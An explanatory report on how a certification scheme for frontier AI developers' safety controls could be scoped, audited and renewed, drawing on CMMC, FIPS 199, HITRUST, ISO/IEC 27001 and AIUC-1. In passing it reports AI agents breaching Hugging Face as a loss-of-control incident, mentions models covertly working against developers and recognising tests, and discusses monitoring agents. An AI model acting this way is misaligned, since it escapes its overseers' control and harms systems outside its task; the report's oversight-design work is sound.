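# Certification of frontier AI safety controls: scoping, auditor independence and renewal

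## What a certification scheme does and who takes part

Certification lets people rely on an organisation without inspecting it themselves. Someone writes down what the organisation must do, an outside body checks whether it does so, and a certificate, valid for a limited time, records the result. *What is certification?* (2021), a short explainer from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), gives the examples of information security, food safety, energy management and health at work.

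The same kind of scheme could cover the safety controls of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A control is a safeguard or procedure that aims to reduce a stated risk and that someone can check. As of early December 2026, no known certificate covered a frontier developer's controls as a whole, so the process for getting one is still hypothetical, though each step is routine in other industries.

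### What a frontier developer's controls are

Some controls guard against misuse. For example, a developer can run a second, smaller model that reads each request and blocks the ones that ask for help with a chemical weapon. An auditor can test this filter by sending it such requests and counting how many get through.

Other controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. A developer might therefore require two named employees to approve any transfer of the weights off its servers, and the transfer log would show whether people followed the rule.

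Developers also run their models in-house, often before anyone outside has access. A control on internal use could log what AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) do on company machines and alert staff when an agent tries to access a system outside its task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a real case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

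A developer can also control the decision to release a model by requiring that a named committee, with the power to refuse, read the test results and sign a written decision before any launch. An auditor would check that the committee signed before the launch and ask whether it has ever refused a release.

A technical test of the model would miss most of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, so an accurate assessment of one component can give a false picture of the company. They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several of the paper's many contributors have an interest in its case for auditing, because they work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain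 from more audits.

Developers commonly bring their controls together in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and how they respond to the results. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might commit to withholding a model that can substantially help someone with no laboratory training make a pathogen until it has better filters and tighter security for the weights. This design is appealing because it keeps controls in proportion to the danger, with inexpensive controls for weak models and expensive ones added only when models become more dangerous. It works only if the tests detect the new ability in time, and the developer normally chooses both the threshold and the response.

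So an auditor who checks a company against its own framework learns whether the company kept its commitments, but not much about whether those commitments were good enough. Brundage and colleagues would also check the company against applicable regulation and industry best practice, and they concede that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards.

### What outsiders cannot see

The framework is public, but the filter's failure rate, the transfer log and the committee's minutes usually aren't. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes test results, readers can rarely tell the exact conditions under which it ran the tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings.

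Buyers therefore have to pay for safety on trust. Suppose one developer spends heavily on safeguards and a rival spends almost nothing but claims to have done the same. Buyers who can't tell the two apart won't pay extra for the careful one, which then bears costs that its rival avoids. Economists call this adverse selection. A certificate is one remedy, provided that it is hard for a company without the controls to obtain. It also saves each customer from having to investigate developers itself, which few have the expertise to do.

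Insurers set prices using evidence about losses and precautions, but there is little evidence about either for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether. Standardised audit findings would give insurers evidence they could use to set prices.

Governments depend on the companies too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that early rules may entrench the wrong practices, that late ones leave the public exposed, and that the companies hold much of the expertise needed to choose between them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, responds by letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and by giving public bodies powers to verify their claims.

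Developers should probably publish more about their safety controls, but publication has limits. A detailed account of how a filter works helps people trying to get round it, some information is a legitimate trade secret, and much of the rest means little to non-specialists. Under certification, a few experts examine the confidential material on everyone's behalf and report a conclusion. This only partly solves the problem, because a buyer who could not judge the developer now has to judge the auditor.

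### One certificate from start to finish

ISO/IEC 17000, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the standard vocabulary for certification schemes. The current edition, *Conformity assessment* (2020), names each role and step in certification.

A certification scheme has an owner, the person or organisation that develops and maintains it. The scheme is a set of rules and procedures that sets out what assessors will examine, which requirements apply and what method to use. ISO/IEC leave the choice of owner open, so it can be a government authority, a trade association or a body that also carries out the assessments. For frontier AI, the owner would write the list of controls and the criteria for passing each one. Requirements may be detailed ("two people approve every transfer of weights") or general ("the developer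 protects its weights against theft"). General requirements stay applicable for longer but leave more to the auditor's judgement.

The developer then applies and proposes a scope: the models, sites, teams and activities that the certificate will cover, and the controls that apply to them. The scope matters because a certificate for the security of a single data centre could be accurate but give a buyer no information about biological weapons risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement when major risks fall outside the scope. She runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, though this warning does not favour her industry.

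Next the auditor gathers evidence by choosing what to sample, testing and inspecting it, and comparing it with the requirements. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To check the two-person rule, an auditor might pick fifty transfers at random from the past year and look for both approvals on each. This tests operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked throughout a period. Reading the written rule would show only whether the control was sensibly designed.

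The certification body reviews the evidence and decides whether the developer has met the requirements. It may be the same organisation as the auditor, but ISO/IEC treat review and decision as separate steps from collecting the evidence. If the developer has met the requirements, the body issues a statement confirming this. The statement carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

Somebody also has to watch the auditor, and this is the accreditation body's job. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial and works consistently. An accreditation body can draw its authority from government, from contracts, from the scheme owner or just from the market's acceptance of it. In most countries accreditation is voluntary, IAF explain, so a certificate may come from a body that nobody has vetted. (The forum itself closed on 1 January 2026 and now refers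 readers to a successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.)

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. They define impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which they explain as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. An audit firm that no developer owns or directs is independent but can still lack impartiality, for example because it badly wants next year's contract.

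After a certificate is issued, the assessor repeats some checks to keep it valid, a process called surveillance. If a control lapses, the certification body can suspend the certificate for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it. Otherwise the certificate runs until it expires. Setting the expiry date is difficult for products that keep changing. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, offers a rule of thumb from cybersecurity that the more detailed a certification is, the shorter its useful life may be.

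### Certification and its neighbours

People use several terms for outside scrutiny of AI interchangeably. "Evaluation" is the broadest. Brundage and colleagues apply it to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that run them. One example is the testing that Britain's AI Security Institute does before a model is released. Such tests have found problems that developers then fixed, but they can be run without anyone first defining what counts as a pass.

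An audit determines how far an organisation meets a set of requirements, so those requirements must exist before the audit starts. ISO/IEC allow a company's own staff to carry one out. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for audits by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. Under either definition, an audit can produce only a report to the board.

Attestation is the act of issuing a statement, after a decision, that the requirements have been met. If the developer makes the statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration; if an independent body makes it, certification. (Where the independent body is vouching for an assessor's competence, the word is accreditation.)

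Licensing differs from all of these because a licence is permission from an authority, and acting without it is unlawful. A developer that can't get a licence can't sell, whereas failing a voluntary certification only loses it a selling point. Both approaches have backers in the industry. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026 to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of deployment in the United States. His plan would begin close to certification and end as something like licensing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

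ISO/IEC distinguish three types of assessment by who carries them out. First-party assessment is done by the organisation under assessment or by the provider of the thing assessed. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a customer. Third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who performs an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party assessment. Investors also count as first parties, so a cloud company that owns shares in a developer could not supply a third-party assessment of it. Regulators who enforce consumer protection law count as second parties because they represent users.

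### Where things stood in December 2026

Frontier developers have accepted outside scrutiny in principle, but there is very little agreement about what it should involve. On 29 September, President Trump and leading figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the findings. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no government certification process and sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. The accord also doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, which is the gap Desai complains of. California has passed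 laws on standards for AI auditors and a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

OpenAI named four outside assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro describes plans for published reports on specific questions, such as whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The plans do not mention a certificate. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to first-party debugging help than the word "assessor" suggests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of embedded assessment.

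News searches up to 4 December 2026 found no scheme that certifies a frontier developer's safety controls as a whole, though they could have missed a private scheme without press coverage. The certificates they found cover smaller or different things. The British Standards Institution launched three AI assessments in October, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The first prepares high-risk biometric systems for assessment under European law, the second tests finished applications such as chatbots, and the third leads to a certificate for how a company manages the risks of a single product or model. The institution also certifies AI management systems under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. American accountants offer SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, together with AIUC-1, a certification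 for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. A frontier developer could obtain several of these without anyone having examined its weight security, its internal use of agents and its release decisions together.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are preparing a body that might own a fuller scheme. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with the other two on standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the target for launch as the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. A Chinese-language summary of that reporting by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planned functions include a system for qualifying independent auditors. In ISO/IEC's terms, the companies being assessed would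 be setting up the scheme owner and perhaps the accreditation body too. No launch had been reported by 4 December.

The accord has moved faster, at least in its commitments. After a White House meeting on 3 December, its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so they may well hire auditors before those standards exist.

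## Matching required controls to a developer's risk profile

To scope a certificate, the developer and the scheme owner first decide which models, training runs, internal uses, contractors and sites it will cover. They then select the controls that apply to them based on the developer's risk profile, meaning the facts about its models, deployment and security that determine how much harm a failure could cause. If either step goes wrong, a developer can pass every check and still be dangerous.

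### Drawing the boundary

The US defence department has unusually detailed public rules for this. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Under the department's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024), a contractor sorts its assets, which can include people and buildings as well as computers, into five categories.

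Systems that process, store or transmit the sensitive information must meet every requirement. Systems that protect them, such as a service that monitors security logs, must meet only the requirements relevant to that protection. For equipment that could handle the information but isn't allowed to under company policy, the assessor reads the contractor's documentation and makes a limited check if something looks wrong. For equipment that nobody can fully secure, such as factory machinery and test instruments, the assessor only reviews the documentation. Other systems are out of scope if they can't handle the information, don't protect systems that do, and are physically or logically separate from those systems.

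Much of this would carry over to a frontier developer if model weights took the place of the government's information. The servers that store or run the model would get the full assessment, and the software that filters requests would be assessed only on the controls relevant to filtering. Staff laptops that could hold weights but shouldn't would get a lighter check, and a payroll system on its own network would be out of scope. The department also excludes computers that only display a remote desktop and send back keystrokes and mouse movements. A developer whose researchers worked on weights solely through such computers could legitimately exclude hundreds of laptops.

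Outsourcing does little to narrow the scope of a CMMC assessment. A provider's services come into scope if its systems hold sensitive information or security data such as logs and passwords. A security centre elsewhere in the same corporate group can also count as an outside provider. For a frontier developer, the equivalents would include the cloud company that hosts a training run and any testing contractor with access to an unreleased model.

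The comparison with documents doesn't hold for AI agents. A firewall can keep a file in one place, but an agent's purpose is to act on other systems. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's (AIUC) July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In it AIUC, a start-up that owns the AIUC-1 standard for agents and also sells insurance for them, writes that an agent's boundary may need to include model versions, instructions, memory, tools, credentials, sub-agents, points of human approval, monitoring and outside parties. So if a developer lets an internal agent change the code that trains its next model, the code repository belongs inside the boundary even though it holds no weights. A workable rule would be to include every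 system that an in-scope agent can alter.

A certificate should also specify the period it covers. If it covers only released models, it misses the months of in-house use before release, and Brundage and colleagues point out that some models never reach an external product. Coverage should begin during training, at the latest when the model first gets access to company systems.

Schemes differ on who decides the scope of an assessment. HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certification is common in health care, leaves the decision to the company being assessed. According to HITRUST's *Assessment scoping*, the company may consider its customers' needs and where confidential data flows, but also its available staff and resources. The US health department's preparedness agency gives organisations similar freedom in ASPR's *Health sector cybersecurity framework*. British government departments,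 by contrast, must justify the scope of their cybersecurity assessments with evidence in the Government Digital Service's *Scoping document* (2025), and the Service must then agree to it. The British arrangement suits frontier AI better, because only the developer knows its systems well enough to propose a scope, but it also gains the most from a narrow one.

### Four ways to select the controls

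CMMC sorts contractors into fixed tiers according to the kind of government information a contract involves, and contractors can't negotiate the requirements. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110, and Compass IT Compliance's *CMMC Scoping Guide* says that all of them apply to systems handling the sensitive information. Level 3 adds 24 more for the information most attractive to foreign governments. The Department of Defense allows the Level 3 boundary to be smaller than the Level 2 boundary, so a contractor can create a more heavily protected zone within an already protected network. Some equipment that gets only a light check at Level 2 gets a full assessment if it falls inside that zone.

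Tiers make certificates easy to compare, because every contractor at CMMC Level 2 faces the same requirements. They work for CMMC because the programme deals with essentially one danger, the loss of information, and its severity depends mainly on how sensitive the information is. Frontier models present several dangers, and one can increase without the others.

American federal agencies start from the damage that a failure would do. Under FIPS 199, a federal standard for categorising information systems, an agency gives each system three separate impact ratings. *Selecting security control baselines*, a chapter from an older edition of the government's control catalogue, writes the result as:

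SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

SC stands for security category, and each impact is low, moderate or high. Confidentiality is about secrets leaking, integrity about someone altering data, and availability about the system being there when people need it. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then turns the three ratings into one by taking the largest:

overall level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

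Under the high water mark rule, a system's overall rating is the highest of its individual ratings. For example, SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Data Classification* rates a system moderate overall if it is low for confidentiality but moderate for integrity.

The agency uses the overall level to choose a baseline, which is a ready-made set of controls. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a baseline for each of the three levels, plus a privacy baseline, in its Special Publication 800-53B. Secureframe, a compliance software company, counts 149 controls in the low baseline. The agency can then adjust the set. Ross and Pillitteri's summary of the publication mentions guidance on tailoring and on "overlays", which are standing modifications for a particular technology or setting. Overlays will matter for developers that publish their model weights.

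The maximum rule is deliberately cautious. If an agency rates one objective high, the whole system gets the high baseline, including controls for objectives the agency rated low. An agency that wants fewer controls has to justify removing them through tailoring.

HITRUST's most thorough assessment, the r2, uses a questionnaire to determine which requirement statements a company must meet. HITRUST's *Factors* describes questions about the company in general, the data it holds, where it operates and the technology in scope, plus optional questions about laws and other frameworks. *HITRUST CSF*, a page by the consultancy Nexurion, estimates that an r2 has roughly 200 to 370 or more statements, depending on the answers. The two lighter assessments, the i1 and the e1, have fixed lists of about 182 and 44 statements by the same estimate.

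A company must answer every question except the compliance ones, which are optional. For every "No", HITRUST also requires a written reason that directly answers the question, which gives an assessor something precise to check. For example, if a company answers that no outside party can reach a system, the assessor should be able to confirm this from the access logs.

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, gives the company the most freedom. The company assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs, and then checks for omissions against the standard's reference list, which has 93 controls in the 2022 edition. It must then produce a Statement of Applicability that lists the chosen controls, explains why they were chosen, records whether they are in place, and justifies leaving out any control on the reference list. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard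 for AI management systems, uses the same mechanism.

Written exclusions suit unusual organisations well, because no standard list of controls could anticipate their needs. However, two companies can hold the same certificate and have rather different controls. To see the differences, a customer would need to read both statements of exclusions, which companies often keep confidential.

A questionnaire seems the best primary method for deciding which controls a frontier AI developer must have. Tiers are too coarse when a developer is dangerous in one respect and harmless in another. Letting developers choose their own controls works when an auditor can cite settled practice to challenge a weak reason for an exclusion, but frontier AI has little settled practice. A developer should still be able to argue that a control makes no sense for it, as under ISO/IEC 27001, but the scheme owner or certification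 body should have to approve the exclusion.

### Why AIUC-1 is not enough

AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is the closest thing to a control list for advanced AI. The July 2026 release has 53 numbered requirements, but AIUC has merged two of them into others, leaving 51 in force. They fall into six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

Most requirements in AIUC-1 have core controls, which AIUC says a vendor should have, and supplementary controls, which the vendor may add. For example, the core controls for requirement D003, on unsafe use of tools, are to restrict the agent to approved tools, cap the rate and size of its transactions, and log each use. Human approval before sensitive actions is supplementary. Some whole requirements are optional, including one for sending high-risk outputs to a human reviewer. AIUC decides which requirements apply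 based on the agent's capabilities, architecture and setting, so AIUC-1 combines a fixed list with some selection by these factors.

This design is reasonable for a company such as one that builds a customer service agent on a rented model, but it is a problem when applied to the model's developer. The core control in requirement F002, on catastrophic misuse, is evidence of what the foundation model developer found when it tested whether the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how it responded. Monitoring for signs of weapons development is only supplementary. F001, on cyberattacks, follows the same pattern. An agent vendor can hardly run such tests itself, so relying on the developer is sensible. But if the developer sought a certificate, its own results would be the main evidence that it was safe.

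AIUC-1 also has no requirement specifically about theft of weights from a developer's servers, internal use of unreleased models, or the decision to publish weights. These are outside an agent vendor's control, but they create much of the risk a frontier developer poses.

A certificate for the developer would not replace one for the agent either. AIUC argues that assessing only the model can't establish whether a deployment has adequate controls, because the tools, permissions and approval steps are added later. The company discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but the argument is sound, because a bank that gives an agent authority over payments creates a risk that the model's developer never saw.

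### Factors for a frontier scheme

A questionnaire for frontier developers would have to begin with capability, rated separately for each risk domain: help with cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and harmful actions that agents take on their own. The ratings should describe the most capable model inside the boundary with its safeguards switched off. Otherwise a good filter would lower the rating, and the lower rating would remove the requirement to have the filter. In risk management terms, the required controls should depend on "inherent risk", the danger before controls, rather than "residual risk", the danger that remains after them.

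Internal deployment should be a separate factor in a developer's risk profile. Useful questions are how many agents run on company systems, what they can change, and whether they start work before safety testing is complete. Several exposure measures that AIUC suggests for banks would apply easily to AI developers, such as the number of critical systems an agent depends on and the time staff need to detect, contain and reverse its mistakes. A developer that would take a day to notice a rogue agent needs tighter limits on what the agent can access than one that would notice in a minute.

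Autonomy and tool access matter for outside customers too. A chatbot that answers questions needs fewer controls than an agent that runs code for hours without human approval, even if both run on the same model.

User access covers who can use the model and on what terms. A developer that lets anyone with a credit card sign up needs filters and account monitoring that work at scale, while one that serves only vetted companies needs reliable identity checks. The developer should also have to report whether customers can retrain the model on their own data, since retraining can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

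Releasing a model's weights changes which controls are possible. A developer can suspend an abusive account on its own service, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so most of the protection has to come before release, through testing, the choice of training data and the decision whether to publish.

The security controls required against theft should depend on how valuable the model weights are to a thief. If good security shortened the list of required controls, the company could drop the measures that earned it the good score. The company's current security should instead determine how far the auditor can rely on the filters, which give no protection once someone has stolen the model.

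Frontier developers already tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, so the rating extends coverage to training as well as adding controls. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links its capability levels to recommended security levels for model weights.

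Anthropic has shown how such a rule can work when the rating is uncertain. In May 2025 it applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although it had not confirmed this. The decision added filters aimed at those weapons and stronger security for the model's weights. A certification scheme could adopt much of this approach, but it would need a common scale, since each company currently defines its own levels and one company's "high" may not match another's.

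### Two invented developers

Suppose a scheme has 12 general controls that every developer must meet, such as a release committee and incident reporting. In each of three risk domains, a developer must also meet 4 controls if its risk is rated low, 10 if moderate and 20 if severe. Each higher rating includes the controls from the ratings below it. These numbers are invented.

Alder is large and keeps its weights private. Its best model can break into well-defended networks, so Alder has a severe cyber rating. Alder also runs thousands of agents that can change its code, so it has a severe rating for uncontrolled agent action too. Birch is smaller and publishes its weights. It hardly uses agents, and its model is weak at hacking but has a fair amount of biology knowledge.

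| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Published |
| Cyber misuse | Severe | Low |
| Biological misuse | Moderate | Moderate |
| Uncontrolled agent action | Severe | Low |
| Controls under the maximum rule | 72 | 42 |
| Controls domain by domain | 62 | 30 |

Under the maximum rule, Alder is rated severe overall and needs 12 + (3 × 20) = 72 controls. If controls are matched to each domain separately, it needs 12 + 20 + 10 + 20 = 62. The ten it would not need are the strictest biological controls, which might include identity checks for laboratory customers and regular attempts by outside biologists to get past its filter.

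Birch's risk is moderate overall, so the maximum rule requires 12 + (3 × 10) = 42 controls. Setting controls separately for each domain would require 12 + 4 + 10 + 4 = 30. Six of the extra twelve concern cyberattacks that Birch's model can't help with much, and the other six concern agents, which Birch hardly uses. The extra controls make Birch's list 40% longer, while Alder's extra ten add only 16% to its list. The maximum rule therefore burdens the smaller developer proportionately more, with controls that seem to add little safety.

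Neither count reflects the fact that Birch publishes its weights. Suppose five of its controls, including a request filter and the power to suspend accounts, work only when Birch runs the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Birch could pass all five on its own website, and the certificate would give no useful information about the downloaded copies.

For published weights, the scheme owner could use an overlay to replace those five controls with others that take effect before release. An auditor might retrain the model to remove its refusals, then measure how much help it gives with biological tasks. Birch might have to remove dangerous material from the training data, or give a small group of testers access first. The release committee would have to record that it understood the decision to be irreversible. The overlay also needs a maximum rating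 above which no developer can publish weights and keep its certificate, because at some level of capability no remaining control would be adequate.

It is easier to choose between the two rules after separating controls that serve one domain from those that serve all of them. Weight security serves all domains, because a thief who copies Alder's model gets both its hacking and its biology capabilities, so the highest rating should set the strength of that control. A biological filter serves one domain, so the biological rating should set its strength.

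There is still a good argument for the maximum rule, because ratings can be wrong. If Alder's model is rated severe for hacking, it is probably a strong model generally, and testers may have underestimated its ability in biology. A compromise would be to forbid any domain rating more than one level below the developer's highest. This would change nothing for Alder or Birch, but it would prevent a developer with a severe rating in one domain from getting a low one in another because of a single reassuring test.

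### How developers could game the scope

The simplest way for a company to make certification easier is to limit the scope to the part of its business with the best practices. Security consultant Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* criticises the standard for leaving room for this. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and with which tools and data flows. A company can also state a narrow scope openly. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, published by an audit firm, offers a sample statement that covers a company's management of AI for a single named product. Such a statement is honest, but it invites the misreading that Desai warns of.

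A developer can also keep something inside the boundary but label it as unimportant. When the Department of Defense introduced the two lightly assessed categories in CMMC, the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *CMMC 2.0 Scoping Guidance Limits the Scope of Cybersecurity Assessments* (2021) that they could limit what assessors examine. The department has some safeguards against abuse. Contractors must list the equipment in these categories, show it on a network diagram, and be ready to justify anything they leave out of scope altogether. Poor documentation or other findings can trigger a check of the equipment that policy keeps away from sensitive information. But the department forbids that check from materially raising the cost or length of the assessment, which limits how far a suspicious assessor can investigate.

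Having an outside party agree to the scope, as in the British government scheme, is the most direct way to guard against a narrow one. The certificate should also list any important exclusions. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be wary of a scope that just says "the agent". If the scope statement were published, buyers could check this without asking each vendor.

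Narrowing the scope of an audit is sometimes good engineering. Contractors under CMMC may isolate the systems that hold sensitive information so that they don't have to secure the whole company to the same standard. A frontier developer that moves its weights into a small isolated network likewise reduces both its risk and the cost of its audit. The auditor has to test whether the network is really isolated, for instance by trying to move a file out or by giving an internal agent a task that would require it to cross the network boundary.

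Omitted internal models are harder to spot because outsiders may not know they exist. A developer might leave out a research prototype, or a large model that it uses only to train smaller ones. The best check is probably to compare the declared list with records of computing use, and Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to these records. Training a frontier model occupies many chips for a long time. If the declared models account for only two-thirds of the computing used in a year, the auditor can ask what the rest was used for and check the answer by interviewing staff.

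Computing records can miss a model that has been retrained for a new purpose, because retraining can take very little computing. The new version may still behave quite differently from the original. A rule that extends the scope to every model derived from an in-scope model would help, and auditors could enforce it by reading the logs that show who copied the weights and where the copies went.

Understating a model's capability is the most worrying tactic, because it shortens the list of required controls while the boundary still looks complete. A developer could test an early version of the model, withhold tools that real users have, or stop after a few attempts. The developer could do all of this without making a false statement, and a lack of effort is difficult to prove.

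Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria instead of validating the company's chosen tests. When scoping, the auditor should therefore decide how much time and which tools a test includes. If the results are inconclusive, the scheme should assign the higher rating, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Auditors can also compare the rating with the company's other statements. A developer that advertises its model to security teams as an expert at finding software flaws will struggle to defend a low cyber rating. HITRUST's rule that every "No" needs a written reason also helps, because it makes a particular person commit to an explanation that later evidence could contradict.

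A developer could also get certified while its operations are modest and then expand. The Department of Defense requires a new assessment after significant changes to the architecture or boundary, such as a merger or a network expansion, but not after equipment additions within the existing boundary and security plan. An AI scheme would need different triggers, because a developer can greatly increase what an agent can do by giving it one new credential. AIUC's list of changes that should prompt reassessment therefore includes new tools, permissions and memory.

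### Whole organisations and the cost of covering them

Certifying the whole company is the surest way to stop developers from choosing a flattering boundary. It also avoids what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", the mistaken conclusions that come from assessing one component alone. Suppose that Alder's public chatbot has an excellent filter, but an unfiltered version of the same model runs on an internal network with weak access controls. A certificate for the chatbot would be accurate but would provide little evidence about whether criminals could gain access to the model's hacking ability.

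The objection to auditing a frontier developer's whole organisation is that it would take a lot of staff time, and few auditors have the skills to do it. They might also cover so much that they learn less about the weights and the internal agents than they would in a narrower audit. HITRUST's *Scoping approaches* offers assessments of a single service or platform as an alternative to the enterprise-wide assessment it recommends for organisations that have already adopted its framework throughout. The Department of Defense permits isolated zones partly so that contractors don't have to secure more than their work requires.

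This is a strong objection to examining everything in equal depth, but a weaker one to including everything in the boundary, because assessors can examine some systems inside it more closely than others. CMMC already works this way, with full assessment for some systems and a document review for others. A frontier scheme could do the same, provided that risk ratings determined the depth rather than the developer's own labels. At Alder, assessors would spend weeks on the agents and weights, and perhaps an hour on the marketing department's image generator.

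Brundage and colleagues would also let individual audits focus on particular areas, as long as the audits together cover everything. Small developers such as Birch could spread the cost by certifying one area at a time, though each certificate would have to make clear what it didn't cover. Even then, the developer should give the auditor a complete list of its models, internal uses and contractors at the start. This takes comparatively little extra work, since the developer needs such a list to apply its own safety framework properly.

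## Choosing the control list when experts have not settled one

A "severe" rating can require twenty controls only if someone has listed twenty that work. Nobody has written a list for frontier AI that most experts accept, so a scheme owner has to borrow from lists made for other purposes or give auditors another basis for judging controls.

### Why experts disagree

If a control applies only when a model reaches a certain score on a capability test, errors in the score affect whether the control applies. Current tests are poor guides to what a model will do outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, says accuracy falls as testers move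 from a single model to a system with tools and then to groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Mallen still finds some results meaningful, including fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of a distant goal.

Developers also disagree about which dangers to test for and how often. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve published frameworks. Only Google DeepMind's covered all four risk domains the study looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Cohere explicitly excluded nuclear risks and self-replication because it considered research on them immature. Naver promised to retest every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, and Microsoft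 promised to retest at least every six months. Most of the others made little or no commitment to a schedule.

A shared scale would help. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross common capability thresholds. It would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations:

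perplexity = exp(−average log-probability that the model gave to each actual next token)

A token is a word or part of a word. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

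Few safeguards have a measured failure rate. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that offered proof that its misuse safeguards were strong enough, and almost none that let outsiders repeat the stress tests. Measuring a low failure rate also takes many tests. If an auditor makes n independent attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred blocked requests are therefore consistent with a filter that misses one in a hundred, and an auditor would need about three thousand to rule out a rate above one in a thousand. This calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real attacks, but real attackers look for requests that work.

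### What developers already promise

A scheme owner could copy good practice from developers' own frameworks if those frameworks agreed on it. Stelling and colleagues, who worked for the French non-profit SaferAI, scored each company's framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four broad areas. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed it for consistency.

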